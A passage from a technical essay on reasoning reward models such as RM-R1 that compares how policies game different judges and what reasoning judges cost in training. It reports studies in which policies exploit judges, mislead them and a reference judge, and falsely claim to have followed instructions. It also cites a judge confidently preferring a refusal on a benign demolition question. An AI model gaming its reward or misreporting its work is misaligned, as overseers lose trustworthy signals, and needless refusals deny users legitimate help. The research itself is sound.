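If ε is 0.0001, there is about a 42 percent chance that the 8,700 or so distillation examples contain no disagreement, in which case imitation would not train the judge to drop the spurious feature. If δ is 0.01, the 64,000 pairs in the reinforcement-learning stage should contain about 640 disagreements, and the chance of finding none is practically zero.

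Part of that contrast comes from the number of examples rather than the training method. Even at the lower rate of 0.0001, 64,000 pairs would have a 99.8 percent chance of containing at least one disagreement, so imitation on that many pairs would almost certainly encounter some too. Chen and colleagues also assume that filtering makes disagreements rarer in the distillation data. That assumption only partly fits RM-R1, because o3 rewrote the quarter of Claude's rationales that were wrong, which kept those harder pairs in the data.

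A bigger limitation of the argument is that training may not find the behavior that earns the most reward. If a judge follows a misleading feature in all seven of its judgments on a pair, GRPO does not push it toward a better one. A judge that resisted the feature 2 percent of the time would get all seven wrong on about 87 percent of such pairs. Distillation may help by making good judgments common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reward.

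The argument depends on correct labels, and it doesn't apply to a spurious feature that agrees with the label on every pair. In that case δ is zero, so training gives the judge no incentive to ignore the feature.

Chen and colleagues found that a formatting marker gave away the rejected answers in part of the Skywork preference data, mostly in math and code. The rejected answers there also tended to span several conversational turns, while the accepted ones had a single turn. Reinforcement learning would not have taught a judge to ignore the marker, and the researchers had to remove the affected data by hand.

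Developers can also create the missing disagreements. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to improve or damage one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and labeled the better version as preferred. They also matched pairs of answers with questions unrelated to them and labeled each pair a tie, so that a reward model could gain nothing by favoring length or formatting. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent, and it doesn't require the reward model to write out its reasoning.

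But any fixed dataset covers only answers that already exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model must not only predict existing labels but also stay reliable wherever optimization pushes the policy. During reinforcement learning, RM-R1 tries new judgments, but always of the same answer pairs. The rate δ in that data therefore doesn't measure how often a shortcut would mislead RM-R1 on new answers that a policy produces later.

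### Training policies against both kinds of judge

The most direct test is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Yale. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge in place of human opinion. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

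Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against these judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Throughout training, the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the training judge's scores rise while the reference judge's fall, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the training judge.

Policies learned to game every non-reasoning judge. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty to the policy's training did not prevent it either.

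Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, by contrast, had reference scores that rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and ended very high. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B parameters, peaked higher than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart but still deteriorated.

The researchers then varied the method to find out what caused the difference. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

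| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | very high |
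| 8B, reasoning, distillation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | very high |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it in training. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference more closely than the distilled 4B judge did, yet policies exploited it. Rubrics written by the reference judge made the 14B judge more accurate but no harder to exploit. Training the 4B judge with reinforcement learning alone produced almost the same agreement as the full recipe, but policies exploited that judge too.

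Longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The judges' agreement scores were 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies exploited the 43-token judge most severely. The 200-token judge produced better policies, but on average they were worse than those trained with the 982-token judge.

When Liu and colleagues inspected the answers, they found that the high-scoring policies had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering well, which weakens the study's apparent support for reasoning judges. The reference judge had rated those answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. A rising score from a strong second judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy's answers have improved.

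Distillation seems to have made the small judges score more like the reference judge, including where the reference judge is wrong. This made them harder to exploit in ways that the reference judge would detect. The policies still exploited weaknesses that the small judges shared with the reference judge, and a developer who relied on the reference scores would have missed the problem.

### What carries over to RM-R1

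Liu and colleagues did not test RM-R1, but its Qwen-Instruct versions were trained like their reasoning judges, with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Although RM-R1 compares two answers instead of scoring one, a smaller experiment with 8B pairwise judges produced the same pattern. The policy exploited the non-reasoning judge openly, and with the reasoning judge it learned to mislead the reference judge as well. RM-R1 would probably resist crude exploits better than an answer-only judge of similar size, but it may not resist all of them.

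Even the favorable half of that prediction is uncertain. In the experiment, the judges imitated the reasoning of the same model that set the labels and graded the policies. RM-R1 imitated Claude and o3, whose reasoning may differ from that of the people and programs that produced its preference labels. It also learned from about 8,700 rationales, a small fraction of what Liu and colleagues used.

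The DeepSeek-based versions of RM-R1 may be easier to game. Because they skipped the distillation stage, they resemble Liu and colleagues' judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also started from models that could already reason. The strongest RM-R1 model on RM-Bench is DeepSeek-based. Reasoning doesn't always protect a reward model, since the policy trained against RRM-32B in the R-Align study collapsed.

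*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found an advantage for answer-only judges, which do not reason. Each policy wrote pairs of stories, the judge chose the better one, and training moved the policy toward that choice. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed tests at every size, but the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. With a 4B reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps and the next largest after about 320, which may mean that more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

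The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the story-writing study were trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation, an approach that also failed for Liu and colleagues. The studies also used different kinds of reference judge. Liu and colleagues' reference reasoned at length, while the reference for the stories gave only a verdict. In each study, the judges that worked most like the reference did better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises the possibility that its answer-only judges simply shared their reference's preferences.

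Two further checks weaken its result as evidence for answer-only judging. A different judge, Qwen3-235B, preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line, so a high rating did not rule out formulaic writing.

Some researchers have trained policies against RM-R1. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used it with GRPO as a baseline for their own judge, Rubric-ARM. *R3* (2025) included it among the reward models in a comparison of policies trained on preference pairs. Both comparisons rely on benchmark scores, which can't show on their own whether RM-R1's rewards keep rising after the answers stop improving, especially when another language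 model does the grading. No published study appears to have tracked this.

Rubric-ARM is similar in design to RM-R1. It writes a rubric, reasons through the criteria and then chooses an answer, and its training combines imitation with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that a policy trained against Rubric-ARM often falsely claimed to have followed instructions, far more often than the model it started from. A policy trained against Rubric-RM, a similar judge that learned only by imitation, rarely made such claims. One comparison between two judges can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference, but it doesn't support the idea that reinforcement learning reliably removes a judge's shortcuts.

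## What slower judging costs in reinforcement learning

A policy can't learn from an answer until the reward model has judged it, so a slow judge delays every training step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the time for a step into four parts:

T = T_sample + T_judge + T_update + T_sync

Each reinforcement learning step includes time to sample answers, judge them, update the policy, and copy the new weights to the machines that sample. Sampling is usually the slowest part because a language model generates one token at a time. Judging with a scalar reward model is quick because the model reads each answer once and generates no text.

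RM-R1 has to write its reasoning as well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *CAMEL* that the 32B DeepSeek-based version writes an average of about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and about 1,100 on RM-Bench.

The extra text does improve accuracy, as Chen and colleagues found when they raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. But they trained a separate copy of the model for each limit, so the experiment shows that judges trained to be brief are less accurate, not what would happen if a developer cut off a finished RM-R1 model early. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, longer reasoning also made a judge harder to game.

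### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, often eight. A scalar model gives each answer a score, which takes eight quick passes. RM-R1 compares answers in pairs, and n answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for eight answers. At 900 tokens per judgment, the options cost:

| How the judge works | Judgments per prompt | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model scores each answer | 8 | 0 |
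| Reasoning judge scores each answer | 8 | 7,200 |
| Reasoning judge compares each answer with one fixed answer | 8 | 7,200 |
| Reasoning judge compares every pair | 28 | 25,200 |
| Reasoning judge compares every pair in both orders | 56 | 50,400 |

Developers sometimes judge each pair in both orders because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. The gap also widens with more samples. Judging all 120 pairs of sixteen answers takes 108,000 tokens, while comparing each answer with a fixed one takes 14,400.

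Comparing every answer with one fixed answer is the obvious way to reduce RM-R1's judging, but it gives a coarser signal. When the judge compares every pair, an answer's reward can be the share of comparisons it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7. An answer compared only with the fixed one either wins or loses, so if all eight win, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from 7,200 tokens of judging. A developer would have to replace the fixed answer with a better one as the policy improved.

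### Judging while the policy samples

Chen and colleagues reply to the cost objection in an appendix. Ordinary training code samples a batch, waits for the judgments and then continues, so the two times add up. They propose that the policy start on the next batch while the reward model judges the current one. The wait is then

max(T_sample, T_judge)

instead of the sum. If sampling takes 60 seconds and judging takes 50, the wait falls from 110 seconds to 60, and the judge adds no delay at all. Chen and colleagues expect the two times to be similar on complex tasks, which would make the practical overhead minimal.

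Overlapping sampling and judging works well against delay but does less to reduce hardware use, because the reward model still generates every token. Suppose sampling and judging run on two equal groups of machines. Without overlap, one group is always idle, and each step occupies both for 110 seconds. Overlap cuts that to 60 seconds. A scalar model that judged almost instantly would need only the sampling group for those 60 seconds, so the reasoning judge still doubles the hardware.

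The reply also depends on the two times staying close to each other. If the 50 seconds covered eight comparisons with a fixed answer, comparing all 28 pairs on the same machines would take about 175 seconds. The policy's machines would then be idle for almost two thirds of each step.

Overlap also makes the policy train on answers from a slightly older version of itself, because it generates the second batch before it has learned from the first. Gholipour and colleagues call this policy lag. Training algorithms can partly correct for it by comparing how likely the new and old versions are to generate the same tokens. A lag of one update seems manageable. The survey lists LlamaRL, a training system that runs one update behind, as making steps up to 10.7 times faster without loss of quality.

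### Costs in a real training run

In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues trained the policy on four servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each and ran the judge on four more of the same servers. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 chip-hours, half of them for judging.

The largest reasoning judge in that study had 8B parameters. It scored answers one at a time and generated about as much text for each answer as RM-R1 does for each comparison. A 32B RM-R1 model has four times as many parameters, so each judgment would need roughly four times the computation.

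With the same hardware and eight answers per prompt, training with pairwise judging took roughly six times as long, so a full 1,200-step run would have lasted about a month. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the quadratic growth in comparisons, and they kept their pairwise experiments small because of it. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and going from 8 judgments to 28 would explain only a 3.5-fold increase. But their reward formula covers each pair in both orders, which would make 56 judgments, or seven times as many.

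Chen and colleagues regard efficiency as "orthogonal" to their main contribution. They compare RM-R1 with DeepSeek-R1, which demonstrated the value of reasoning models before other researchers made them more efficient. They also see an advantage in a reasoning judge's ability to use more computation on harder problems, which a scalar model can't do. Setting efficiency aside is reasonable in research, but it is harder for a developer with a fixed budget, because the chips that run the judge could instead train the policy for longer or sample more answers.

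### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

CAMEL takes the idea of spending more on harder cases further than RM-R1, which writes a rationale for every pair. It is a 14-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen3 and trained on the same three data sources as RM-R1. It first gives a verdict as a single token, and the software measures its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

c = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

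If c reaches a threshold, the first verdict is final. Otherwise the model writes a comparison of the answers and gives a second verdict. At the default threshold of 5, the first verdict is final only if the model assigns it at least 148 times the probability of the alternative.

A model trained this way could learn to repeat its first verdict and invent reasons for it. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict and showed the model every training pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, so that one of the two first verdicts was always wrong.

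| Test | Threshold | Cases with written reasoning | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 10.2% | 105 | 93.5 |
| RewardBench | 5 | 32.7% | 298 | 94.2 |
| RewardBench | 7 | 74.2% | 560 | 94.3 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 16.7% | 219 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench | 5 | 41.3% | 505 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 76.1% | 784 | 87.2 |

Raising CAMEL's threshold from 5 to 7 nearly doubles the tokens it writes on RewardBench, for a gain of 0.1 points. On RM-Bench, the extra reasoning adds 2.3 points. At the default threshold, CAMEL writes one third to one half as many tokens as RM-R1 because it skips the reasoning in some cases. When it does reason on RewardBench, it writes about 900 tokens, as RM-R1 does. A batch isn't finished until its slowest judgment is, so the wait may shrink less than the token count.

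The accuracy comparison with RM-R1 is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues report lower scores for the same default setting, 92.4 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench. The 32B DeepSeek-based RM-R1 model scores 83.9 on RM-Bench, between the two CAMEL figures, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate on that benchmark. CAMEL also starts from a newer base model. Still, it comes this close with less than half the parameters and half the text, which is a substantial saving.

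Two of the paper's examples show where the method works and where it fails. When CAMEL compared answers to "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", it narrowly preferred a refusal at first, then generated reasoning that identified the question as being about a game and changed its verdict. For a question about demolishing an old building on the user's own property, it preferred a refusal with high confidence, so the gate skipped the reasoning. When the researchers forced it to generate reasoning anyway, the reasoning supported the refusal.

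At the default threshold, 12.5 percent of CAMEL's confident verdicts on RM-Bench were wrong, and written reasoning would have corrected 385 of those 877 errors. Such errors could matter more in RLHF than on a fixed test, because a policy could learn to produce answers that CAMEL confidently but wrongly rates higher. The policy would be rewarded for those answers, and the gate would never trigger the reasoning that might catch the problem. Developers would also have no rationale to inspect for those answers, or for any of the 59 percent of RM-Bench cases that CAMEL decides without written reasoning.

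A cascade divides the work between two models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a fast model that reads two answers and outputs one number for how much better the first is. It passes uncertain pairs to a strong reasoning judge. The fast model may be uncertain because people would disagree about the pair, in which case a stronger judge may not help much, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. The researchers try to isolate the second kind with

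u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where φ is the fast model's numerical description of the pair, Σ is larger in directions that the training data covered poorly, and λ sets the scale. Pairs with a high u go to the reasoning judge. With the same number of calls to that judge, this rule beat choosing pairs at random, both on benchmarks and in the quality of the trained policies. As with CAMEL, only the pairs that get the slower treatment come with reasons.

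*CAMEL* measures uncertainty by the gap between two verdict probabilities, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a related signal, the gap between a judge's scores, on 500 prompts. Using that gap to decide which cases needed a better judgment captured 5 percent of the possible gain, while using the width of the judge's stated confidence intervals captured 26 percent. This doesn't refute CAMEL, because a gap between scores isn't the same as a gap between verdict probabilities, but a developer should check that a gate beats random selection before relying on it.

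### Moving the reasoning into a scalar model

Another approach pays for a generative model's judgments once, during the reward model's training, and then uses a scalar model in RLHF. RM-Distiller does this in three steps. A teacher model takes a rejected answer and corrects it with as few changes as possible. If an answer says that L[0] gives the last element of a Python list, the teacher changes it to L[-1] and leaves the rest alone, so that length and style can't explain which version is better. The teacher then scores both versions, and the scalar student learns to reproduce the gap by minimizing

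( (r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l) )²

where r is the student's score, s is the teacher's, and w and l mark the better and worse answers. If the teacher gives them 8 and 5, the student should put them 3 points apart. Finally, the student keeps practicing ordinary text generation on the teacher's answers, which helps it retain its knowledge of language.

With GPT-4o as the teacher and no human labels, this gave a 3B student a RewardBench score of 79.5, compared with 70.3 for ordinary training on the teacher's preferences. A Llama-3-8B policy trained against the improved student also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, with a length-corrected win rate of 20.1 percent instead of 17.9. The student needs no more compute to judge than any other scalar model of its size.

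But the student did not acquire RM-R1's resistance to style. Its score on RM-Bench's hard items rose from 13.6 to 32.2, which is still worse than guessing, while the 7B Qwen-Instruct version of RM-R1 scores 59.7. On data that already had good labels, the method lowered the hard score by 1.2 points. Zhou and colleagues used teachers that don't reason at length, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode off, so a teacher like RM-R1 might pass on more. The student would still give only a number, so a developer could read the teacher's comments on the training pairs but not the reasons why the policy's new answers scored as they did.

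LatentRM keeps the written reasoning and changes what produces the final score. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, use one model to write a rubric, an evaluation of each answer and a score out of 10. A second model reads all of this and outputs the scores that count. ("Latent" refers to the statistical treatment of the reasoning, which is ordinary readable text.) Training maximizes

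E[ log p(y | x, z) ]

where x is the prompt with its answers, z is the written reasoning, y is the correct ranking, and p is the probability that the scalar model gives to that ranking. The writer therefore earns reward for text that helps the scalar model rank the answers correctly, even if the scores in the text are wrong.

Lee and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from the same 4B base model and data. On RM-Bench's hard items, the plain scalar model scored 61.6, the generative model 75.9 and LatentRM 81.3. They then used each to train a policy for 100 steps. The LatentRM policy won 58.5 percent of comparisons with the scalar model's policy but only 51.5 percent with the generative model's, which is too close to 50 percent to show a difference.

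LatentRM is still much slower than a plain scalar model because it writes before it scores. It saves time over RM-R1 by judging all the answers to a prompt together, so eight answers need one long evaluation instead of 28 separate ones. The loss of readability is subtler than in the other methods. Every judgment comes with reasons, but the written scores can favor one answer while the final scores favor another. Lee and colleagues count this as a strength, since the final scores often give the correct ranking when the written scores are wrong. But a developer who reads the text to understand a reward may find reasons for preferring an answer that received a lower final score.
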